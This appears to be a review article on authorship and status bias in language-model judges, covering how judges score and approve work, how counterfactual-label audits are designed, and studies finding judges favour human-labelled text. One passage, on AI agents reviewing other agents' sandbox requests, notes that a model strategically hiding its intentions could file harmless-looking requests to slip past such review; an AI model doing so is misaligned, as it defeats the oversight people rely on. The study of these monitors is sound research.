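# Authorship and Status Bias in Language Model Judges

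## What is a language model judge, and how can it learn who wrote the work?

A language model judge is a language model used to score a piece of work, compare two pieces, or approve or reject one. Language models are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they learned to reply to text by training on very large amounts of it. Researchers began to use them as judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures mainly counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer. Models now mark essays, review code and grade one another's replies. Popov reports in *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) that leading economics journals adopted an AI tool, Refine.ink, in 2026 as a step in assessing manuscripts before publication.

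Such a verdict may depend on who produced the work, or who seems to have, as well as on the work itself. People who rely on the verdict usually assume that it depends only on the work.

Suppose a web shop has a fault that lets customers use the same discount code twice, and someone submits a nine-line patch (a proposed change to a program's code) that fixes it. A judge built on Claude receives the same nine lines four times, each time in a new conversation. The first prompt attributes the patch to the judge itself, the second to Gemini, the third to a principal engineer with twenty years' experience, and the fourth to a student in a first programming course.

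### Scoring, comparing, approving

When a judge scores, it receives one piece of work and returns a number. The prompt for the discount patch might ask how correct it is from 1 to 10, and the reply might be 7. Many prompts include a rubric, a list of what each score or criterion requires. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) wrote a rubric for code patches in which a 9 or 10 meant that the patch should pass every test. Judges may use much less than the full scale. Popov collected 10,944 marks from three current models on a scale from 0 to 10, and all the marks lay between 2.5 and 6.8, partly because Popov chose four mediocre documents to leave room for marks to rise. A shift of a few tenths is a larger share of that range than of the full scale.

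In a comparison, the judge receives two pieces of work and picks the better one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare chatbot answers this way in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, when the method was new. The judge might receive the nine-line patch as A and a forty-line rewrite of the checkout page as B, and reply "A". Some prompts allow a tie. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a version with two kinds of tie, "both good" and "both bad", and report that models agree with people more closely when they compare than when they score.

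Two better-known biases, neither related to authorship, are also easiest to see when a judge compares answers. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, such as first rather than second. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour the longer answer even when it is no better. One judge prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) instructs the model to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants.

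An approving judge answers yes or no, sometimes with a third option. Khullar and colleagues let models approve a patch, block it or escalate it. For the discount patch, the whole reply might be "approve". In this format, a small change in the judge's assessment either has no effect or changes the decision. If a team accepts every patch that scores 7 or more, an author's name that lowers the score by half a point makes no difference to a patch that would have scored 8, but it causes one that would have scored 7 to be rejected.

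### Where the verdicts go

A judge whose scores are used to train another model is called a reward model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program can often score mathematics and code by checking the result, but no program can check whether medical advice is complete and well put, so developers use a judge instead. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which each question has its own rubric and the judge gives each attempt a single score. In its experiments with five judges on medical and scientific questions, the choice of judge alone substantially changed the quality of the trained model, so a judge's preferences can carry over into the model trained on its scores.

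Sometimes the judge is the model being trained. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that it dropped conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify, and had the model grade attempts against rubrics while it learned to produce them. *SIGMA* (2026) also has a model grade its own answers, with one yes-or-no criterion per call, and uses the share of "yes" verdicts as the reward. A judge can also compare attempts. In a prompt from *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the judge sees two agents' attempts at the same programming task, both of which passed the tests, and must pick the one that shows better debugging and editing.

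Code review is the second use. A developer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, and in many projects someone else must approve it before the change goes in. GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, sells a reviewing model called Copilot. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, from March 2026, Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site, and over 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. In August GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent, so Copilot may now review a change that Copilot wrote. Less than a week later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced a setting, off by default, that counts a Copilot approval towards those a project requires.

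Judges also supervise other AI systems. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise work that people cannot fully check themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. Some proposals have models do part of the checking. In debate, for instance, a judge weaker than the system under review reads arguments about an answer before it decides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses the judge's decisions as training rewards. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading developer using such protocols in production.

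Simpler forms of supervision by models are already in daily use, though. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe one at OpenAI. The company's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and must ask before it acts outside it. A separate Codex agent now answers those requests in place of the user. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Trębacz and colleagues warn that this does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, since such a model could still file a request that looks harmless.

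### Four routes to the author

Gu and colleagues write the judge's task as a formula:

E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the work, C is the context around it (the instructions and any earlier conversation), ⊕ joins the two, P_LLM is the model and E is the verdict. An authorship cue is anything in x or C that indicates who produced the work. It can be a stated label, metadata or the work's position in the conversation, all of which are part of C and can be removed by a careful engineer. It can also be the style of the text, which is part of x and can't be removed without changing the work.

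A stated label is a phrase in the prompt such as "a principal engineer wrote this patch". It need not be true, so researchers can attach any author to any work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used two minimal labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", and attached each to both work the judge had produced and work it had not.

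Metadata is information that travels with the work without being part of it. For code, the main source is the commit record, the log entry that stores each change with its author's name. Coding assistants can add a line there that credits the model as co-author. File names are another source. Popov submitted identical documents under six names, including "Document.md", "Document_from_Sergey.md" and "Document_from_Claude.md", and the three judges gave them different average scores. The experiment did not quite test real metadata, because the service that passed the requests to the models cut off the names of uploaded files. Popov instead wrote each name into the prompt, where it worked much like a label.

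How a cue reaches the judge may matter. In a small side test with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a single document, a file name containing "Claude" raised the average mark from 3.56 to 4.25 through the original service. When another Claude model passed the text to Sonnet in the prompt, the two marks were almost equal, at 5.57 and 5.58. With a real uploaded file, the Claude name lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49. This is too little evidence to establish a rule, but it is a reason not to assume that a cue has the same effect by every route. Some judges also gather their own context. Copilot's reviewer, for example, reads linked issues and earlier pull requests, where it may find names that nobody put in its prompt.

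The position of the work in a conversation can suggest who wrote it, even when nothing names an author. Chat systems divide a conversation into user turns and assistant turns. If the discount patch appears in the user's turn, after a request to rate "a proposed code patch", anyone could have written it. If it appears in the assistant's previous turn and the user then asks for a rating of the patch above, the conversation implies that the judge wrote it. Khullar and colleagues call this implicit attribution, in contrast to explicit attribution by a label. They also tested an arrangement in which the model writes a patch and rates it within one reply. Implicit attribution can be false, just as a label can, because researchers can insert a patch the judge didn't write into the assistant's turn. The usual way to avoid this cue is a fresh context, a new conversation in which the judge sees the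 work without the exchange that produced it, though a commit record or a recognizable style can still suggest the author.

Style can still be a clue to who wrote the work when all other clues are gone. Popov mentions favourite words such as "load-bearing", a liking for dashes, and the cadence of the sentences. In a patch, the comments and variable names might give similar clues. In *SIGMA*, the judge sees only the task and the answer, in a separate call with no earlier conversation, so only the answer itself could indicate that the judge's own model wrote it.

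A model can be identified by its choices as well as its wording. Chae and colleagues gave ten models the same 200 prewritten sentences, each describing an ingredient for a story, and had each model pick the 20 most useful, thirty times. From the selections alone, a simple statistical classifier identified the model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The classifier had labelled selections from every model for comparison, which a judge normally lacks. The selections therefore contain information about which model made them, but the result does not show whether judges detect it. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own output from that of others without a label.

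### What a cue conveys

Whatever its route, a cue can carry several sorts of information at once. The four labels on the discount patch, shown to a judge built on Claude, differ like this:

| Stated author | Self or other | Human or AI | Named model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | Self | AI | No | Not stated |
| Gemini | Other | AI | Yes | Gemini's reputation |
| Principal engineer | Other | Human | No | High |
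| First-course student | Other | Human | No | Low |

A status cue conveys the author's standing, such as expertise, seniority or institution. Only the last two rows differ in status alone. If the judge gives the patch a 7 when it is labelled as the judge's own and a 6 when it is labelled as Gemini's, the judge may be lenient towards itself or may have a low opinion of Gemini, and we can't tell which from the two scores. Chae and colleagues left model names out of their labels for this reason. Changing the label from Gemini to the principal engineer causes a similar problem, because it both replaces an AI with a human and adds twenty years' experience. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) separates those two changes by using "human" and "expert" as different labels, alongside "LLM" (large language model) and "unknown".

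Even a brief label can convey more than it states. "Unknown" draws attention to a missing author, unlike a prompt that doesn't mention authorship. A personal name indicates a human but may also suggest an ethnic background, so Popov included the name Chen as well as Sergey to check for that.

### When a shift counts as a bias

If the task is to judge the work, the same work should get the same verdict whoever is named as its author. Whether the nine lines stop the second use of the discount code does not depend on whether the student or the engineer wrote them. A verdict that changes with the name therefore depends on something other than the work, and by this standard it is biased, however small the change and whichever author gains.

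The standard applies to averages, because a judge's marks for the same work vary between runs. When Popov repeatedly sent GPT-6.1 Sol the same document under the same file name, 95% of the marks fell within about 0.3 points of their mean. If the engineer gets a 6.8 and the student a 6.6, from one reply each, the difference could easily be chance. A shift in the average also doesn't show which mark was right. If the patch averages 7 under one name and 6 under another, at least one of those averages is wrong, but finding out which requires an outside check, such as a test suite.

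A judge can prefer its own patch to a different patch by Gemini without breaking the standard, because its own may be better. The standard also applies only to judging the work. Someone deciding how closely to inspect a patch, rather than whether it is correct, might have good reason to ask who wrote it.

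## How do researchers test whether the author's name changes the verdict?

In a counterfactual-attribution audit, researchers give a judge the same work several times, changing only the stated author, and compare the verdicts. Popov took the approach from hiring studies in which economists changed the names on CVs and found that employers responded to some names more than to others.

### From the works to the verdicts

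Researchers should choose works that the judge has not seen before and on which its verdict could plausibly change. Popov used four unpublished documents, saved them as plain text to limit hidden metadata, and kept a hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare summaries in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, and built a new collection because the usual test sets are probably in the models' training data. Two answers in a comparison should also be close in quality. If one patch fixes the discount fault and the other doesn't run, a label is unlikely to change the choice, and the audit will find no effect.

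Researchers keep the text and the rest of the prompt fixed and change only the label. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added one short sentence per answer, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author". The labels can still differ in small ways besides the author they name. Their human labels use the verb "written", while their AI label uses "generated".

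The researcher then sends the requests in random order. If all the "human" prompts ran on Monday and all the "AI" prompts on Tuesday, an overnight change to the service would look like an effect of the label. When the judge compares answers, the researcher also varies which one comes first. Repeating the request in the same order is not enough, because a consistent judge can still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges whose verdicts barely change from run to run but still strongly favour one position.

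Each request needs its own conversation, or the judge could repeat its previous mark. Many repetitions average out the variation between runs, and they are cheap to run. Popov collected 10,944 marks for about 36 dollars. The researcher then compares the results under each label with those from the blind condition, in which the prompt gives no author.

### The arms of an audit

An arm is one version of the prompt. Suppose Gemini wrote the nine-line discount patch. A full audit might have these four arms:

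| Arm | Sentence added to the prompt | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | The verdict with no stated author |
| True label | "Gemini wrote this patch." | The effect of stating the real author |
| False label | "A principal engineer wrote this patch." | The effect of a name that does not match the text |
| Placebo label | "This patch is item 14." | The effect of adding any sentence at all |

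Researchers need the false label to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the text. If every patch labelled "Gemini" really is Gemini's, a low average score may be due to either the name or the patches.

The placebo matters because language models react to almost any change of wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer on 14.1%. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, though the first alone would look like gender bias.

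Repeating the unedited prompt is not enough to rule this out. Yang and colleagues also re-examined a study of medical triage with two Llama models from 2024. Of 24 effects, 14 exceeded the models' ordinary variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 were indistinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase. On one triage question, the smaller model changed its answer 6% of the time when the paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and 14% of the time when it altered 60%. A placebo should therefore be about as long as the label it replaces. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), for example, the placebo replaces a note that cites a source with a plain factual restatement of the same length, in the same place and format.

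Tapwal and colleagues show that a placebo label can shift a judge's verdicts almost as much as an authorship label. They gave judges pairs of near-equivalent summaries. In a sample of 100 pairs, two human readers called 94 and 92 of them ties. With no labels, the judge Gemma-2-9B chose summary 1 in 540 of 1,000 pairs. When labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to older software, it chose summary 1 every time. With badges that looked credible but carried no information, it still did so 960 times. Without this placebo test, the whole shift would have appeared to come from authorship. All five judges in the study were small models from 2024 or earlier, and the results have no confidence intervals, so they are more useful as a warning about study design than as an estimate for current judges.

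### Separating the label from the text

The simplest test of self-preference compares the marks a judge gives its own work with the marks it gives everyone else's. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that this can confuse bias with a real difference in quality. A two-by-two design avoids the problem by crossing the actual author with the stated one. Here are invented average marks from a judge that reviews some of its own patches and some of another model's:

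| Actual author | Label: the judge's own | Label: another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Another model | 6.4 | 6.0 |

If the researcher used only true labels, they would see just the 7.4 and the 6.0 and might report that the judge favours itself by 1.4 points. Changing only the label shifts the score by 0.4 (across each row), while changing only the patches shifts it by 1.0 (down each column). By the standard of the previous section, only the 0.4 is clearly a bias.

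Chae and colleagues used this design and analysed it with a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the separate effects together and allows for repeated marks from the same judge and for the same work:

score = β₀ + β_L·label + β_A·actual + β_LA·(label × actual) + (1 | judge) + (1 | work)

Let "label" be 1 when the prompt attributes the work to the judge and 0 when it attributes it to another model. Let "actual" be 1 when the judge really produced the work and 0 otherwise. The coefficients then mean the following:

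- β₀ is the expected mark for another model's work with the "another model" label, 6.0 in the example.
- β_L is the change when the label on that work switches to "your own", 0.4 in the example.
- β_A is the difference between the judge's work and the other model's when both carry the "another model" label, 1.0 in the example.
- β_LA is the extra effect of the "your own" label when it is true. In the example it is zero, because the label adds 0.4 in both rows. If the 7.4 were an 8.0, the label would add 1.0 to the judge's own work and 0.4 to the other model's, and β_LA would be 0.6.

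When β_LA isn't zero, the average effect of the label over both kinds of work is β_L plus half of β_LA.

The two terms in brackets are random intercepts. One gives each judge its own starting level, because some judges are stricter than others. The other does the same for each piece of work, so that three marks for one patch don't count as evidence from three different patches.

Chae and colleagues also matched the works for quality. They paired a judge's own selection of story ingredients with another model's only if the judge's blind marks for the two differed by at most 0.25 on average and by at most one point on each criterion. β_A was close to zero, as it should be if the matching succeeded, while β_L was clearly positive. However, because the matching relies on the judge's own marks, two selections with equal marks may still differ in ways the marks don't capture.

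A model with only random intercepts still assumes that the effect is the same size for every judge. Adding a random slope lets the effect vary between judges. In the blind part of their study, Chae and colleagues estimated that judges gave their own selections 0.18 points more than others' on average. The 95% confidence interval was 0.13 to 0.23 with random intercepts alone, but widened to −0.08 to 0.44 with a random slope. The estimate was the same, but the judges differed so much that it no longer supported a general claim about judges.

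### Counting changed verdicts

When judges give scores, researchers usually measure the mean score shift, which is the average score under one label minus the average under another. Comparing both averages with the blind condition shows how much each label contributes to the shift. If a patch averages 7.2 when labeled as the judge's own and 6.8 when labeled as another model's, the shift is 0.4. A blind average of 7.0 would mean that the first label raises the score by 0.2 and the second lowers it by 0.2. If the blind average were 6.8, the whole shift would be a bonus for work labeled as the judge's own.

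Comparisons need a different measure because the judge returns a choice instead of a number. Marioriyad and colleagues define the verdict shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but their tables report the difference in how often the judge chose the first story before and after the swap. GPT-4o, for example, chose the first story in 78% of pairs when that story was labelled "human" and the second "unknown", and in 64% when the labels were swapped, so the study gives a verdict shift rate of 14%. *The Judge Who Never Admits* calculates its rates in the same way. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in this calculation, so the result can be much smaller than the proportion of verdicts that flipped.

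Take an invented audit of 100 pairs. The judge picks answer A 62 times when A has the "human" label and B has the "AI" label. After the labels change places, it picks A 48 times. The net shift is 14, but these totals don't reveal how many individual choices changed. All three columns below fit them:

| Choice before and after the swap | Fewest flips | An intermediate case | Most flips |
|---|---|---|---|
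| A, then A | 48 | 40 | 10 |
| A, then B (follows the human label) | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| B, then A (goes against it) | 0 | 8 | 38 |
| B, then B | 38 | 30 | 0 |
| All flips | 14 | 30 | 90 |
| Net shift | 14 | 14 | 14 |

A net shift of 14 could therefore come from a judge that changed 14 verdicts or from one that changed 90. To tell which, the researcher has to compare the two verdicts on each pair and report the flips in each direction. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) does this for phrases of confidence and doubt. Its "verdict switch rate" adds the verdicts that went from correct to incorrect to those that went the other way. Both measures are abbreviated VSR, so their figures are easy to compare by mistake.

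Ties complicate the count because a label may turn a win into a tie without reversing it. Tapwal and colleagues measure three movements away from the blind results: towards the answer the label favours, towards the other answer, and into a tie. Their main measure is the first movement as a share of all three. This share reaches its maximum of 1.00 if every verdict that moved went towards the favoured answer, even if very few moved, so it has to be reported alongside how many verdicts moved.

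Counting flipped verdicts can also miss a real effect. If a label lowers the probability that a judge will approve a patch from 95% to 85%, the judge's most likely answer is still "approve". Yang and colleagues recommend comparing these probabilities directly, but developers of closed models such as Claude don't provide them. Researchers can instead estimate them, more slowly, by running the judge many times and calculating the share of approvals.

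### Measuring the judge's own inconsistency

Some verdicts flip when nothing at all has changed. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical inputs. The temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words, was zero, which many people expect to make a model repeat itself exactly. For each comparison, Ayyagari took every possible pair of runs and calculated the share that disagreed:

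flip rate = number of disagreeing pairs of runs ÷ [R(R − 1)/2]

R is the number of runs. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so if the judge picks A nine times and B once, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree and the flip rate is 20%. The average rate over all comparisons ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for the least stable combination of judge and benchmark.

The average flip rate understates the problem for an audit. Among the comparisons on which Gemini 2.5 Pro ever changed its choice, the flip rate was about 40%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found that the instability was concentrated: two older OpenAI models never changed their choices on many of 29 tasks, but each had a flip rate above 20% on eight others. These are likely to be the close calls, which audits choose on purpose. Rates also vary a good deal between studies. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same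 judgment in all three runs on only 61.3% of the cases from one benchmark. Researchers therefore have to measure the noise level on the same judge and the same works, rather than take it from another paper.

In the earlier case with 30 flips, 22 went towards the human label and 8 went against it. A researcher might run the original prompt twice, without changing the labels, and find that 16 of the 100 choices differ, about 8 in each direction. The judge's inconsistency would then be enough to explain the 8 flips against the human label and about 8 of the 22 towards it, leaving roughly 14 attributable to the label. If the same judge had made 90 flips with the same net figure of 14, its inconsistency could account for only a small part of them. The label would be moving many verdicts in both directions, depending on the pair, and the net figure would badly understate its influence.

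*The Silent Judge* relied on zero temperature and a fixed random seed to make its results reproducible. Given what Ayyagari found, the paper's smallest shifts, such as 3 points in 100 pairs, could be noise. Ayyagari recommends running each judge at least five times.

Averaging repeated marks from one judge reduces the noise but leaves the bias in place. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, the temperature setting caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated marks, depending on the judge, but hardly affected how strict each judge was on average. Averaging therefore doesn't make a biased judge's marks fair, but it helps an audit by making the bias easier to see.

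### How many repetitions are enough?

Popov calculated the number in advance with a standard formula:

N = kσ²(z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

Δ is the smallest shift the audit should be able to detect, here 0.1 points on the 10-point scale. σ is the typical spread of the marks after allowing for document and label. The estimate from a pilot of 484 calls to a free model is 0.536. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. Setting z₂ to 1.28 gives 90% power, meaning that an audit of this size would detect a real 0.1-point shift nine times in ten. With these values, N is about 302 × k.

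The factor k depends on which labels the researcher compares. It is the sum of the squared weights in the comparison. "Chen" against "Sergey" gives each name a weight of 1, so k = 1² + 1² = 2. The three AI names against "Sergey" and the neutral file name gives three weights of 1/3 and two of 1/2, so k = 3 × (1/3)² + 2 × (1/2)² = 5/6. Averages over several labels are less noisy, which is why this comparison needs fewer marks. Popov had four documents, each of which supplies one mark per label in every round, so dividing N by 4 gives the number of repetitions:

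| Comparison | k | N | Repetitions (N ÷ 4, rounded up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three AI names against "Sergey" and no name | 5/6 | 252 | 63 |
| Judge's own family name against two rivals | 3/2 | 453 | 114 |
| "Chen" against "Sergey" | 2 | 604 | 151 |

Popov gives 152 for the last comparison, and rounding in the published σ can explain the difference. The audit used 152 repetitions throughout. Because Δ is squared, detecting a shift half as large would require four times as many repetitions, or about 600. The three judges were more consistent than the pilot model, so the audit could detect average shifts of 0.02 to 0.06 points with 80% power.

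The small confidence intervals can obscure a limit of the formula, which is that another thousand repetitions would make the results for these four documents more precise but give almost no information about other documents. In a second study, Popov therefore used 90 texts with only 12 repetitions per label, and based the main tests on the 30 writing tasks the texts came from instead of on the individual marks.

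### When the average is close to zero

A small average shift can mean that the label hardly matters, or that its effects on different documents cancel out. In Popov's comparison of "Chen" with "Sergey", Gemini 4 Argon scored the "Chen" version an average of 0.05 points lower on a 10-point scale across all four documents. But the "Chen" version scored 0.24 points higher on a sample exam answer and 0.35 points lower on a book extract. The other two documents shifted by −0.11 and +0.01.

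The average shift is useful for policy questions, such as whether a journal's judge disadvantages authors with one kind of name overall. It is a poor guide to the effect on a single document, such as the book extract that lost 0.35 points. An audit should therefore report both the average and how much the shift varies between documents. Some of that variation is chance, especially with few repetitions, and has to be subtracted first. Popov subtracted it and divided the remaining variance into a part that persists across documents and a part specific to each one.

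### Common faults

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write blog posts and judge them without labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. That is more conditions than many audits use, but the results are still hard to interpret. The study used only ten blog post titles, so one or two unusual posts could noticeably change the totals. Each set of false labels also changed every name at once. In one set, ChatGPT's posts were labeled as Gemini's, Gemini's as Claude's and Claude's as ChatGPT's. When the judge then picked the "Claude" post more often as the best of three, the name "Claude" may have helped it, or the new names on the other two posts may have hurt them. Changing one label at a time would have separated these explanations.

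The posts were also unequal. In the blind arm, the other two judges chose Gemini's posts only 7% to 12% of the time. A win rate that low can't fall much further, so the same label could appear harmless on Gemini's posts and very damaging on Claude's. Tapwal and colleagues had a similar problem when judges preferred language models' summaries to those by older software, often because the models' summaries were better. To deal with this, they had one model write two paraphrases and attached the labels to those.

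Many audits try only one wording per label, so their results apply only to that wording. A judge may react differently to "a human expert in the field" and "a principal engineer with twenty years' experience", though both convey expertise. A simple remedy is to test several wordings and check that the effect appears with each one.

A judge can be unsuitable for this test if it gives nearly everything the same mark, because its marks can't show much preference for anything. Including it can also distort the average across judges. In Chae and colleagues' study, two of the ten judges put at least 81% of their marks on two neighbouring scores for every criterion.

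An audit with many labels, judges and documents involves many tests, and some can show an effect by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 120 tests of effects that don't exist would produce about six false alarms. Popov registered the main hypotheses before collecting the marks and used a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. The breakdown by document had no such correction, so the shifts on single documents are best treated as leads to test in a larger audit.

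## Do judges score the same text differently when told a human or an AI wrote it?

Most of the judges that researchers have tested score the same text differently depending on the label, and most of them favour the text labelled as human. The size of the effect varies widely. In an experiment on models from 2025 and earlier, swapping the labels changed about a third of the choices. With three models from autumn 2026, a file name that credited an AI lowered the score by little more than 0.1 points out of 10. Newer models may be less biased, but the studies also differ in what they asked the models and how.

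*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) reported an early sign of the bias in models that look up documents before answering a question. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral all favoured documents that carried a human author's name over documents marked "AI".

### Literary style

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, gave people and models the same pairs of texts. One text in each pair came from *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. For thirty of the styles, GPT-4 wrote the other version. The evaluators picked the version that matched the style better. One group saw no author labels, another saw the true labels, and a third saw them swapped. In a second study, 14 models each wrote all thirty exercises and then judged every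 model's versions against Queneau's.

This is how often the evaluators picked the AI version:

| Evaluators | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Shift from true to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, GPT-4's versions | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, all models' versions | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

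The labels shifted the models' choices about two and a half times as much as the people's. All 13 models in the first study favoured the human label, though GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, favoured it much more than the rest. In the second study, the labels turned the models' slight preference for the AI versions into a clear preference for Queneau's.

In the second study, swapping the labels reversed 32.5% of individual verdicts. The net shift was 25.8 points, so about 29% of verdicts must have moved towards the human label and about 3% against it. If that 3% is a fair guide to the judges' ordinary inconsistency, very little of the shift is noise.

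The original human label, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)", named a famous author, while the AI label read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin repeated the test with "Human-authored" against "AI-authored", and again with "written by a human" against "written by an award-winning AI". The shift stayed about the same size, so it doesn't depend on Queneau's name. However, the book is well known, and some judges may have been trained on it. A judge that recognised Queneau's text might discount a label crediting it to an AI, which would probably make the measured shift too small.

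In some exercises the label outweighed evidence in the text. The lipogram exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version breaks the ban nine times. The models picked that version in 11 of 38 trials when it was labeled as AI, but in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human. People picked it less often under the human label, in 6 of 33 trials compared with 12 of 31. The models' choices changed even more in the Cockney exercise, where they picked GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 trials under its true label and 35 of 39 under the human one. With the labels swapped, Claude Sonnet 4 called the heavy phonetic spelling in Queneau's version "nearly incomprehensible". The samples are small, and Haverals and Martin chose these exercises as striking cases.

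### Human, AI or both

Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, asked judges for scores instead of choices and added a label for joint work. ChatGPT wrote three fairy tales in Italian in the style of Roald Dahl. Four older judges (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1) then filled in a questionnaire about each tale, with the author given as "Human", "AI" or "Human+AI". Each judge completed the questionnaire 100 times for each combination of tale and label, for a total of 3,600 questionnaires.

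On a scale from 1 to 7, judges rated the tales' beauty at an average of 5.34 when they were presented as human work, 5.25 as joint work and 4.92 as AI work. When judges rated from 1 to 5 whether the tale could win a literary prize, the averages were 3.09, 2.71 and 2.35, in the same order. Tales presented as joint work scored almost as high as those presented as human work on beauty, but about halfway between the other two on the prize question.

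The beauty question is a better test of bias than the prize question because it concerns only the story. The prize question asks the judge to predict what a jury would do, and a jury might well turn down a story by an AI. The labels made little difference to answers to yes-or-no questions about content. For example, the judges reported violence in 33.0% of questionnaires under the human label and 30.7% under the AI label. The prompt named the author three times, which may have made the label hard to ignore. Since every prompt named an author, we can't tell from the results whether the human label raised the scores or the AI label lowered them.

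### One AI's name against another's

Judges may also treat some AI names more favorably than others. Saraf and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 as both writers and judges of blog posts. The name "Claude" tended to raise a post's standing and "Gemini" to lower it, whichever model had written the post. Without labels, Gemini voted its own post the best of three 45.3% of the time. This fell to 11.3% when its posts were correctly labeled and rose to 51.4% when they were labeled "Claude". Claude voted for its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% when they were labeled "Claude" and 18.5% when they were labeled "Gemini".

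Saraf and colleagues report that votes shifted by up to 50 percentage points between labelling conditions, but that scores shifted by at most 12 points out of 100 when the judges rated the posts one quality at a time. They also write that judges favoured posts labelled as their own. Gemini's votes contradict this, since it voted for its own posts least often when they carried its name. The exact sizes of these shifts deserve little weight because the study used so few posts and changed all the names at once.

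### File names on current models

Popov tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, all recent models in autumn 2026. The first study used four documents that Popov had written without AI help: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a sample exam answer and a book extract. The judges marked the quality of the writing under six file names.

Popov's main comparison set the three AI names against "Document_from_Sergey.md" and the plain "Document.md" taken together. The AI names scored 0.09 points lower with Sol and 0.20 lower with Argon, but 0.12 higher with Sonnet. Popov reads the last figure as a preference for AI-labelled work over human-labelled work. The comparison group, however, mixes a human name with no name at all. Rearranging Popov's published figures separates the two. The table gives the average mark under each name relative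 to "Document.md":

| Judge | "Sergey" | "Chen" | Judge's own family | Two rival families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

On average, none of the three judges scored the AI names above the human name "Sergey". Sonnet gave them the same average score, and the file with no name a lower one. Sol and Argon scored the AI names 0.15 and 0.25 points below "Sergey". The judges differed on whether an AI name scored higher than no name, but all three scored the human name above no name, which roughly fits the order that Marioriyad and colleagues found in older models: expert, human, AI, unknown. The judges did not consistently favour their own model families.

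The second study replaced Popov's documents with AI-written ones. Models from the three companies each wrote on the same 30 topics, which gave 90 academic texts, essays and reports. Popov added the file names "Catherine" and "v2" and collected 25,920 marks. This time the judges agreed closely:

| Judge | AI names minus human names | 95% interval | Topics on which AI names scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
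| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.11 | −0.13 to −0.10 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.12 | −0.16 to −0.08 | 26 of 30 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.13 | −0.15 to −0.11 | 30 of 30 |

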